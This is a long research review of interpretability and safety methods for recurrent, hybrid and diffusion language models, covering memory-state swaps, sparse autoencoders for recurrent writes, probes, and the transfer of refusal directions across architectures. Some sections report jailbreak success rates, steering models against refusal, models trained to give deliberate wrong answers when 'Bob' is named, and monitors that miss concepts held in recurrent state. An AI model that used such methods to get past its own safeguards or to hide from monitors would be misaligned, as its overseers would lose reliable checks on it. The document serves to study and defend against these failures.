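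Erasing half of a model's memory creates a condition that never arises in normal use, which could explain some of the collapse. The team therefore also combined the cache from one passage with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first passage in the language of the second, which is much harder to explain as the result of damage.

This seems important for safety because a system prompt that forbids something is also an instruction about how to answer. The study did not test refusals, but if they work like the language instruction, an auditor could find the prohibition intact in the attention cache and still not know whether the model would obey it.

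The recurrent state did retain some of the content. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the state tended to wrongly accept "sleep" as one of the listed words. It also accepted "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the general meaning and the parts of words but not which parts belonged together, and that the model can't look things up in it.

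*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) describes models that were told that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers mostly carried "Alice" forward to an attention layer, which looked up "garden". But in four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The recurrent layers must have done the lookup in those cases, because no attention layers remained.

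The other three hybrids did not show this effect, and neither architecture nor training explained which models did. An auditor evidently can't tell which memory to search just from knowing that a model is a hybrid.

### An SAE for what the layer writes

Swapping whole states shows that the memory matters, but it doesn't separate the items stored in it. Jack Young's *WriteSAE* tries to separate them by breaking the memory down into individual writes.

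In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent mechanism in Qwen3.5, each head keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The first term scales down the old memory by a forget gate α_t and erases some of what it held under the key k_t. The second term writes the new value v_t under that key, with strength β_t. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, introduced in Kimi Linear, as another version of this rule.

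The product k_t v_tᵀ is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector, here v_t. For example, a key of (1, 2) and a value of (3, 5) give the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). With keys and values of length 128, each write is a matrix of 16,384 numbers, but the 256 numbers in the key and value are enough to specify it.

An ordinary SAE's atoms (the directions it adds up to rebuild an activation) are vectors, so they can't replace a matrix. One could flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an SAE on that, but each atom could then blend as many as 128 separate writes. WriteSAE instead restricts every atom to the form w_i v_iᵀ, where w_i acts as the key and v_i as the value, so that an atom can replace a single write.

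Young trained 2,048 atoms for one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and 316 of them were active on held-out text. The atoms he examined closely responded to things like punctuation next to list numbers, pieces of newly introduced names, and continuations of factual statements.

The main experiment is a replacement test. At a token where an atom is active, Young removed the model's own write, inserted the atom at the strength the SAE gave it, and let the model continue. He then measured how far the next-token probabilities had moved from the original, and compared this with the shift caused by deleting the write. Inserting the atom caused a smaller shift than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In a version for Mamba-2-370M, it did so at 88.1% of positions. On three other models, the results were near chance.

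| Model | Recurrent mechanism | Atom does less damage than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet, without a forget gate | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 45.3% |

The Qwen3.5-4B result is the most worrying, since that model has the same mechanism as the 0.8B version and is only five times larger. The test covered one head, so others might do better. But the SAE for the 4B model reconstructed its state more accurately than the SAE for the smaller one, and replacing a write with one of its atoms still worked no better than deleting the write. In DeltaNet, the best-aligned atoms matched the model's writes almost perfectly in direction, and replacement failed there too. So neither accurate reconstruction nor a close match in direction reliably shows that an atom does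 what the write did.

Doing less damage than deletion is also a weak test. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the median damage from inserting the atom was 63% lower than from deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was less than 30% lower. Even in layer 9, inserting the atom changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time, compared with 63–70% for deletion. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that deleting every write at which the best-aligned group of atoms was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

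The method's success on Qwen3.5-0.8B may not depend on the special shape of its atoms. Young also trained an unrestricted SAE on the unrolled state and reduced its atoms to rank-1 afterwards. It scored 91.36% on a subset of the test, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, the matched atoms did help, scoring 82.9% against 76.3% in a like-for-like comparison.

### Predicting the effect of a write

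Young also derived a formula for how a small added atom changes the score of a given token later in the text:

Δℓ ≈ G · (w_i · q_t) · (v_i · u)

G is the fraction of the write that survives until the model reads it. It is approximately the product of the forget gates between the write and the read, so if the gate is 0.99 at each of 50 tokens, G is about 0.61. The next factor, w_i · q_t, measures how well the later token's query matches the atom's key. The vector u is the row of the model's final matrix for the token in question, and the last factor, v_i · u, measures how strongly the atom's value points towards that token. If any factor is zero, the write has no effect on the token.

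On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula matched the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix he estimated G numerically by least squares, which makes a high R² easier to get. When he used the formula to choose new writes in advance, it predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time but barely predicted its size (correlation 0.16).

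The direction was enough to partly control the output. Young wrote the direction given by the formula into the memory at three consecutive tokens, at three times the normal strength. Tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. The same edit never worked for tokens that had started much lower.

On Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, the formula's R² was slightly negative, which is worse than always guessing the average. The edit also had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. These results are a little surprising, because *LinearKV* describes Mamba-2's update as simpler than Gated DeltaNet's, with the same kind of rank-1 write and a fade by a single number. The first two factors should if anything be more accurate there. WriteSAE treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal and shapes its atoms to match, so the problem may be in those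 atoms or in the path from the layer's output to the token scores.

The atoms also depend heavily on the SAE's training run. When Young retrained the SAE from different random seeds, the number of atoms of each type stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, about half of residual-stream features recurred in nearly every run, though with a looser threshold of 0.7. Researchers could tolerate this instability if they only wanted to edit a model once, but for now it rules out a shared catalogue of labelled memory atoms.

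### A bottleneck in layer 20

A less ambitious approach is to find where the memory limits the model, without decoding what the memory holds. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) broke Mamba-130M's weights into sparsely used components and measured how each layer relied on them. Layer 20 of 24 (counting from zero) stood out, and they traced much of the effect to one set of bias parameters that helps control how strongly new input updates the state.

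They then divided the layer's activations into 768 parts, which they call subspaces. Of these, 668 varied strongly with the state updates. They multiplied the activations by 5 in the 435 subspaces whose removal clearly hurt accuracy, and by 2 in another 155 whose removal made little difference. The amplified subspaces make up 77% of the layer, a large share for a bottleneck.

This steering needs no retraining, and the team tuned it once per model on general text. It improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks covering question answering, reading comprehension, instruction following and long contexts. Some combinations of model and benchmark showed no gain, such as Mamba-2 on trivia questions.

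The benefit of steering appears to shrink as models get larger. On RULER, a long-context test, steering raised the average score by 5.8 points for the 130-million-parameter Mamba, 1.9 points at 1.4 billion and 1.7 points at 2.8 billion. The contexts were also short, at 1,000 tokens for RULER and 256 for LongBench v2, on which even the smallest Mamba scored 100%. Memory limits matter most in much longer texts, so these tests don't show whether steering relieves them.

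The evidence for the mechanism is also inconsistent. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report their largest gain for Mamba on IFEval, an instruction-following test, but in their comparison of steering targets, the IFEval score is 72.5% with or without steering. Removing layer 20's activations entirely raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 77%. They suggest that information is so concentrated there that either spreading it out or removing it helps. That may be right, but if deleting a component works as well as amplifying it, we can learn little from the experiment about what the component does.

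The team also retrained Mamba with a modified design, which raised the 130M model's average RULER score from 72.6% to 81.7%. The design combines several changes, including some sparse attention, and the team did not test each change separately, so the gain could have little to do with layer 20.

### Tools and scale

A new memory mechanism needs new methods for tracing information as well as for decoding it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts a transformer technique, cutting the link between two tokens, to Mamba and uses it to trace how facts move between tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) works backwards from a model's output through each Gated DeltaNet update and scores how much each input token contributed.

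It also helps to know how long each part of the memory lasts. *GateSight* (2026) calculates a half-life for every recurrent head in Qwen3.8-27B from its average forget gate. An average of 0.99 gives a half-life of 69 tokens, and 0.999 gives 693. Across 2,428 documents, the heads' half-lives spanned several orders of magnitude, and the heads with long half-lives were nearly always the same ones. Someone looking for an instruction from the top of a long document could start with those heads.

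Half-lives are easy to compute for a model of any size because they come directly from the gates. The evidence for methods of identifying what the memory holds or does is much weaker at scale. WriteSAE's replacement test has succeeded only on models below a billion parameters, though amplifying some of its atoms cut line breaks by a third in Qwen3.5-4B. The bottleneck steering has been tried on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small gains. The largest Qwen3.5 is about 500 times the size of the model on which WriteSAE works best, and Kimi K3 is even larger.

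For safety work, state swapping looks like the best tool to scale up first. It requires no trained dictionary and gave clear results on two hybrids with different recurrent mechanisms. One experiment would be to combine the attention cache from a prompt that includes a safety instruction with the recurrent state from one that doesn't, and see whether the model still refuses.

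## Do probes and steering vectors carry over?

Probes and steering vectors are simpler than sparse autoencoders. Each is a single direction in a model's activations, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to compute one.

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. For a behaviour z and activations h at layer ℓ, it is

v_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ | z) − mean(h_ℓ | not z)

A researcher steers a model by replacing h_ℓ with h_ℓ + αv_ℓ as it runs. The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) on requests the model refuses and (1, 1) on requests it answers. The refusal vector would be the difference, (2, 0).

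The same vector can also work as a probe, with v · h as the score, but it is rarely the best one. A good probe discounts dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, because that variation blurs the score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses along a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ means less correction for that covariance. At very large λ, w_λ is just v. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to v than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So even within one model, a direction that detects a concept well may be poor for steering.

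"Carrying over" can mean repeating the method on a new model, by running fresh examples through it and computing a new vector, or moving an existing vector from one model into another. Repeating the method only requires the new model to have some direction for the behaviour, whereas moving a vector requires a known relation between the two models' activations. Some of the studies below seem to contradict each other mainly because they tested different kinds of transfer.

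### Repeating the recipe on recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues ran the first test in April 2024. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text, using the same chat data for both. They then computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The vectors came from two-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

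Steering changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in the transformer (for hallucination). These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so they overstate the effect of steering at a typical layer. For several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, steering did almost nothing. The method could be applied to Mamba without changes, but its effects were fairly weak on both architectures at this size.

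The team compared two 7-billion-parameter models, RWKV-v5 and Llama-2-7b-chat. RWKV responded to steering less strongly but more consistently than Llama. The two models had different training, so the architecture may not be the reason for the difference.

Paulo and colleagues also tried state steering, which applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state. It changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects combined. This is probably because changing the activations already affects the state.

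Because the state carries a change forward, a single edit can be enough. Paulo and colleagues computed a state vector from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it once, just before RWKV began a story about dogs. The whole story came out in French. Afendulev and colleagues later found that hybrids keep instructions about the answer's language mostly in the recurrent state, which fits well. (WriteSAE edits the state one write at a time, whereas this method shifts all of it at once.)

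The tuned lens also worked. It refines the early predictions of the logit lens. Intermediate layers may express information in slightly different coordinates from the last one, so the tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ until the early prediction resembles the final one. Paulo and colleagues trained these lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's lenses were less accurate than the other models' at the same relative depth, and in the earliest layers they mostly returned the input token. The team suspects this is because Mamba uses one matrix for both reading and writing tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

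### Probing a model that has learned to err

In the test most relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe passes if it still identifies the correct answer when the model gives the wrong one.

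Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A difference-of-means probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, and logistic regression averaged 0.76 and 0.69. For another method, the summary table lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer, but the 0.52 is probably an error, because the transformer's task-by-task results for that method average 0.71.

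Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mamba, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 for sentiment and 0.49 for modular arithmetic. Mamba could barely do modular arithmetic even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find. An anomaly detector, meant to flag when a model has switched to its erroneous mode, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76–0.82) than on the transformer (0.81–0.85).

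All these probes read the residual stream, so they could miss information stored in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured how much they miss. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words. The lens relies on an estimate, averaged over 1,000 prompts, of how a small change at one point in the network would alter the final layer's vector. They fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state, then used both to look for concepts a model needs but doesn't output, such as the intermediate step in a two-step question.

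On Mamba-2, the state lens recovered these concepts better than the residual lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six types of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.795 for order of operations in arithmetic, against 0.460 for the residual lens, and 0.706 for correcting typos, against 0.303. Rhyme planning in poetry remained hard to read, with a score of 0.101. In all four Mamba models tested, combining the state and residual lenses beat the residual lens alone on at least five of the six types. A monitor ported from a transformer will run on Mamba's residual stream but may well miss concepts that a state lens would show.

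Steering through the state was less reliable than reading from it. Wang and Reid could often get a model to name a concept they had written into the state. But when they replaced a concept in the middle of a chain of reasoning, such as Brazil with Mexico in a question about language, the models often answered "Mexico" instead of "Spanish". In Mamba-3, an edit to the state that worked on its own sometimes failed when they also edited the residual stream.

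### Moving a direction into another model

Two models that represent refusal equally clearly will normally use different coordinates, because training starts from random weights. A researcher therefore has to align the two models' activations before transferring a refusal direction from one to the other.

To do this, one runs the same texts through models A and B, collects the paired activations, and fits a linear map:

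h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and the moved vector is M v. A probe needs different treatment because it turns an activation into a score. In model A that score is w · h_A. To compute it in model B, one needs a map N in the reverse direction, with h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting gives

w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀ w) · h_B + constant

so the moved probe is Nᵀ w. Sadeghi and Becker used these rules to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment among Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. Moved probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's performance above chance. Moved steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes did in 11 of 12 cases, although the study's preset criteria left nine of those cases inconclusive.

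Two thirds of these transfers were between a hybrid and a transformer, because Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, though the study presents them as a comparison between model families. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on Wikipedia text unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment, so a map could carry the probes across only if the two models already arranged these concepts in corresponding ways.

Earlier work had moved steering vectors between ordinary transformers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved them between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2, using a map fitted to the models' output vocabularies. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a rotation to take concept directions from Gemma to Llama, and kept much of the effect of steering with Llama's own directions. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many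 Layer Maps* (2026), a refusal vector from a small Llama worked on a larger one in 89% of tests with a learned matching of layers, but in only 2% when layers were matched by relative depth. For one Qwen model, relative depth worked better, at 52% against 20%. Layer choice made this much difference even between transformers, so a failed transfer to Mamba could easily come from a bad choice of layer.

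### The refusal direction beyond transformers

In transformers, a single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses a request. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether the same is true of other architectures. They studied two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), two pure state-space models (Falcon-Mamba-7B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B), the recurrent RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B.

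The transformers' refusal direction, copied without a map, has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with Falcon-Mamba's own. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the copy is no closer to Falcon-Mamba's direction than a random vector would be.

A flexible linear map creates the opposite problem. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted one, even random directions from the source model landed close to the target's refusal direction, with a cosine of up to 0.515. They therefore also used a stricter map that can only rotate:

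R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

X_s and X_t hold the two models' activations on the same prompts, one column per prompt. The constraint prevents R from stretching or squashing the space. If the singular value decomposition of X_t X_sᵀ is U D Vᵀ, then the solution is R = U Vᵀ.

They first had to rescale every dimension of both models to a common spread. This raised the cosine between the moved refusal direction and Falcon-Mamba's own direction to 0.998, from only 0.68 (from Llama) or 0.35 (from Mistral). In the original coordinates, the full map is therefore a rotation plus a rescaling, which is a little less rigid than a rotation alone.

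A harm probe moved this way from Llama to Falcon-Mamba scored an AUROC of 1.00, as did the native probe. As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts, and the moved probe's score fell to 0.33. For RWKV-6 and Zamba2, it scored 0.43 and 0.52 with mismatched pairs, and 1.00 with the correct pairs.

Perfect scores can hide differences, so Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a harder test using XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The unsafe prompts are sorted into categories such as privacy and discrimination. The researchers fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories and tested them on the eighth, repeating this for each category. On discrimination, the hardest category, the moved probe scored 0.75 and the native probe scored 0.78. Both averaged 0.95 across all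 eight categories, and the moved probe beat the shuffled control every time.

This is good evidence that a moved probe works about as well as a native one, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that the architectures share one representation. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and can turn any one direction into any other. The fitting prompts mixed harmful and harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups was probably among the strongest patterns in the data, and the rotation would have aligned it first. The mismatched control presumably paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would ruin the alignment even if that difference were all the models had in common. Shuffling prompts only within each group would be a more informative control.

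There is also reason to doubt that one rotation aligns everything. Rotations preserve angles, but the paper reports different angles across models between the refusal direction and the shift that a role-play jailbreak causes in the activations. In Llama's residual stream the cosine is between 0.5 and 0.65, so the two point in broadly similar directions. It is −0.30 at Falcon-Mamba's layer output and −0.49 in RWKV-6. This isn't decisive, because the rescaling step changes angles and the measurements come from different points within a layer. Still, it seems safer to conclude that the models share a refusal direction than that they also share the angles between it and other directions.

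The moved direction also affects behaviour. Amplifying Llama's refusal direction inside Falcon-Mamba cut the success rate of a common jailbreak from 97.0% to 28.5%. Deleting a moved direction weakened refusals more than deleting a random one did, by a clear margin in the Mamba models and a narrower one in RWKV-6.

Moving a probe is most useful when there are few labelled examples for the new model. One test used 64 labelled prompts, a 5% false alarm rate, and a category of harmful prompts that neither probe had been trained on. A probe moved from Llama caught 74.2% of these harmful prompts, and a probe trained directly on Falcon-Mamba caught 62.8%. The moved probe had the benefit of Llama's much larger set of labels, as it would when someone ports a monitor to a new architecture. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones.

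### Estimating the direction from a layer's fresh output

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the residual stream. A researcher can average either the update alone or the running total after the addition. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this choice greatly affects steering. In a transformer, they estimated the refusal direction from the attention output, in Mamba from the layer's output, and in RWKV-6 from time-mix, a component that combines information across tokens.

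They separated where they estimated the direction from where they added it, and kept the size of the push constant. The numbers are the share of jailbreak attempts that an automated judge counted as successful.

| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

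In Mamba the top two rows have to agree. The layer contributes only the update, so the next layer receives r + F(r) + αv wherever one adds the vector. The bottom row shows the effect of a different vector. There the model had stopped working, and most of the 100% is repetitive, broken text that the judge mistook for compliance with harmful requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan's explanation is that the residual stream mixes the contributions of all earlier layers, so a direction taken from it disturbs many things besides refusal. In their tests, the feed-forward output also worked in transformers, although it moves no information between tokens, so mixing tokens isn't what makes a site suitable. Steering the input to the same layer in Mamba failed, so being close to the right site isn't enough.

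The strength of the push explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and earlier work. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba with some success using vectors estimated from the residual stream, and the original refusal direction in transformers also came from there. Bosco and Srinivasan tried very small pushes and found a narrow range in which the residual direction does work. In Llama, a push of 5% of the activation's size cut successful attacks from 27.5% to 7.5% while the text stayed fluent. At 10% the text began to break down, and at 15% none of it was coherent. Falcon-Mamba had a similar range with a smaller benefit. Paulo and colleagues also scored the probability of an answer letter, which wouldn't reveal broken text. The residual stream can work, but estimating from the fresh output is more practical because it leaves more room for error.

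RWKV-6 fits this pattern less well. Adding the refusal direction to the time-mix output, at a quarter of that output's usual size, cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 17.5%. Adding a random vector of the same size raised them to 82.5%, so this part of the model is sensitive to almost any disturbance. Yet adding the same refusal direction to the residual stream had no effect, even at larger absolute sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the location of the edit doesn't matter. Adding the direction estimated in the residual stream, at four times the stream's own size, also left both the attack rate and the fluency of the text unchanged. An edit that large should disrupt almost any network, so the result needs an independent check.

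### A defence that ties with a fixed reply

Bosco and Srinivasan used the refusal direction as a defence. A linear probe checks each prompt once, and if it detects harm, the system adds the direction throughout the answer. The table shows the success rate of one jailbreak, which is designed to force the model to begin its answer by complying.

| Model | Type | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
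| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |

The RWKV-6 result rests on 40 prompts. It amounts to a fall from 19 successful attacks to 11, and the confidence intervals overlap.

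A much simpler system, which returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fires, does equally well. In a direct comparison on Falcon-Mamba, both systems stopped every attack. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed message, compared with 32.5% with no defence. The paper acknowledges this and treats the steering defence as a test of the direction.

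Steering, unlike the fixed message, also makes longer answers less coherent. The results above come from 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, only 10.5% of Falcon-Mamba's steered answers to the same jailbreak were coherent, and 23.5% of those to a role-play jailbreak. No tested steering strength both stopped the attacks and kept the text readable. The probe is therefore the part worth carrying over to defend a new architecture today.

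Even the probe can fail in a way specific to one model. A probe trained only on plain prompts tends to fire on the wording of a jailbreak template, whether or not the request inside is harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same template to the training data fixed this in both transformers, in Falcon-Mamba and at Zamba2's attention output. At Zamba2's Mamba output, the probe still fired on every harmless request in a template. The refusal direction from that output steers well, so good steering doesn't guarantee that a probe at the same output will be usable as a monitor.

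Steering also needs an existing behaviour to amplify. Codestral-Mamba, a coding model based on Mamba-2, represents harm clearly enough for a probe to reach an AUROC of 1.00, but it seldom refuses anything. Steering it towards refusal had no effect until the text became incoherent. Light safety training is the likely cause, since steering works well on Falcon-Mamba, another pure state-space model.

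### Diffusion models and a missing map

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) used the same method on three diffusion models, including LLaDA-8B. They computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, with one pass per prompt, then applied it at every layer, token and denoising step. This strongly affected refusals in all three models. A direction computed from English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa.

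In a left-to-right transformer, the tokens before a user's request can't contain information about it, so researchers take the direction from tokens after the request. In a diffusion model, every token can draw on every other, and directions taken from tokens before the request worked nearly as well. Steering had most of its effect during the first denoising steps. Steering only during the last few had little effect, presumably because the model had already filled in most of the answer.

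The team then applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model, and measured no change. They concluded that safety representations depend on the architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan reached nearly the opposite conclusion nine months later.

The two results are compatible because Shnaidman and colleagues copied the vector without an alignment map. Bosco and Srinivasan's raw copy was almost exactly perpendicular to the target's own direction, and a copy from LLaDA to Llama would probably be too. A raw copy between two separately trained left-to-right transformers should fail for the same reason, so we can learn little about diffusion from the null result.

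A fair test would take little compute. Both models can read the same prompts in one pass without masking, which gives the paired activations needed to fit a map between them. One could fit the map on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, use it to transfer the refusal direction each way, and repeat the transfer between two ordinary transformers for comparison. If the mapped direction still had no effect, there would be a real case that refusal depends on architecture. I would guess that it has some effect, since LLaDA is a transformer inside, but the cross-architecture results so far all involve models that write left to right.

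### When the tool breaks inside the transformer

Steering can also become less effective when the architecture stays the same. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and steered it against the refusal direction under different conditions.

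Steering only the final answer, with the model's original reasoning left in place, changed the decision in 39% of cases. Removing the reasoning raised this to 70%, so the written reasoning evidently supports the refusal and counteracts the vector. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, the decision changed in 94% of cases, about what one would expect in an ordinary model. Keeping that steered reasoning but applying no further steering changed the decision in 48% of cases.

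The vector therefore keeps working if it is applied from the start, but loses over half its effect if it is applied only after the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, but the range from 39% to 94% is far wider than the gap Paulo and colleagues saw between Mamba and a matched transformer. Before attributing a weak result to recurrence, someone who ports refusal steering to a recurrent reasoning model should check what the model had already written when steering began.

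## Does preference training work on recurrent and hybrid models?

The failed attempts on Codestral-Mamba suggest that steering can only strengthen a refusal the model has already learned. Models learn to refuse through training, and much of that learning comes from preference training. If preference training failed on recurrent layers, a better probe would do little to make up for it.

Preference training works on recurrent and hybrid models in practice, usually with no change to the recipe. The difficulties come from the numerical behaviour of the recurrent state and from converting a trained transformer into another architecture.

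### What the loss needs from a model

DPO starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt x: an answer y_w that people preferred and an answer y_l that they rejected. Training minimises the average of

L = −log σ( β [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally a copy from just before DPO. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference is enough to reduce the loss on a preference pair to a given level.

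The preference score, s, is everything inside σ. At the start of training the two models are identical, so s is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, with β = 0.1, s becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss uses only the model's probability for a whole answer, which for any left-to-right model is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A transformer computes these using its cache and Mamba computes them from its recurrent state, but the product enters the loss in the same way. RLHF is similarly independent of architecture. A reward model scores complete answers, and training raises the expected score while a penalty keeps the model close to the reference. The only extra requirement is that the model generate answers during training, which causes some trouble for recurrent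 layers.

### Diffusion models have to estimate it

Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model gives an answer, because it is a sum over every order in which the model could fill in the tokens. Researchers instead use a lower bound, the ELBO (evidence lower bound). To estimate it, they hide a random share of the answer's tokens, measure how well the model restores them, and average over many maskings. A few maskings give a noisy estimate, and DPO needs four estimates per preference pair, one for each answer under each of two models.

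The noise makes training erratic. It also biases the loss because −log σ is nonlinear. Suppose the true score is 0, so the correct loss is 0.69. If the estimate is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the scores average to 0, but the losses average to 1.13.

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the variance of the estimated score bounds both kinds of error, so they reduced it in three ways. They drew eight maskings per estimate, which takes eight times as much computation. They gave each masking its own randomly drawn share of hidden tokens, which lowers the variance more than drawing several maskings at the same share with the same amount of computation. They also showed the same masked texts to the model being trained and the reference model. An unusually hard masking then lowers both estimates, and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.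 If each estimate has a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, compared with 2 for independent maskings.

The team trained LLaDA-8B this way on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose by 4.7 points on GSM8K (school math problems), 4.0 on IFEval (instruction following) and 4.3 on Arena-Hard (graded chat answers). So the method can improve a diffusion model's answers, but none of these benchmarks tests refusals.

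*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes DPO with the same substitution on diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning has been harder to stabilise. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that noisy ELBO estimates still destabilise it, and proposes changing how the model generates its training answers. Preference training is therefore possible on diffusion models, but it is more demanding and relies on an approximation that left-to-right models don't need.

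### From converted chat models to production hybrids

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of preference training on hybrids in *The Mamba in the Llama*. They replaced many of the attention layers in chat transformers with Mamba layers, which takes much less compute than training a hybrid from scratch.

The conversion relies on the similarity between linear attention and recurrent models. In the recurrent update rule, C corresponds to the query, B to the key, and the input x to the value. The team therefore copied the attention layer's query, key and value weights into the parts of the Mamba layer that produce C, B and x. Only the parts that control forgetting and timing were initialized from scratch. The team left the feed-forward layers unchanged, assuming that they hold most of the model's knowledge.

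Copying the weights was essential. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers out of 10, a half-converted model scored 6.69 with the copied weights and 1.04 without them.

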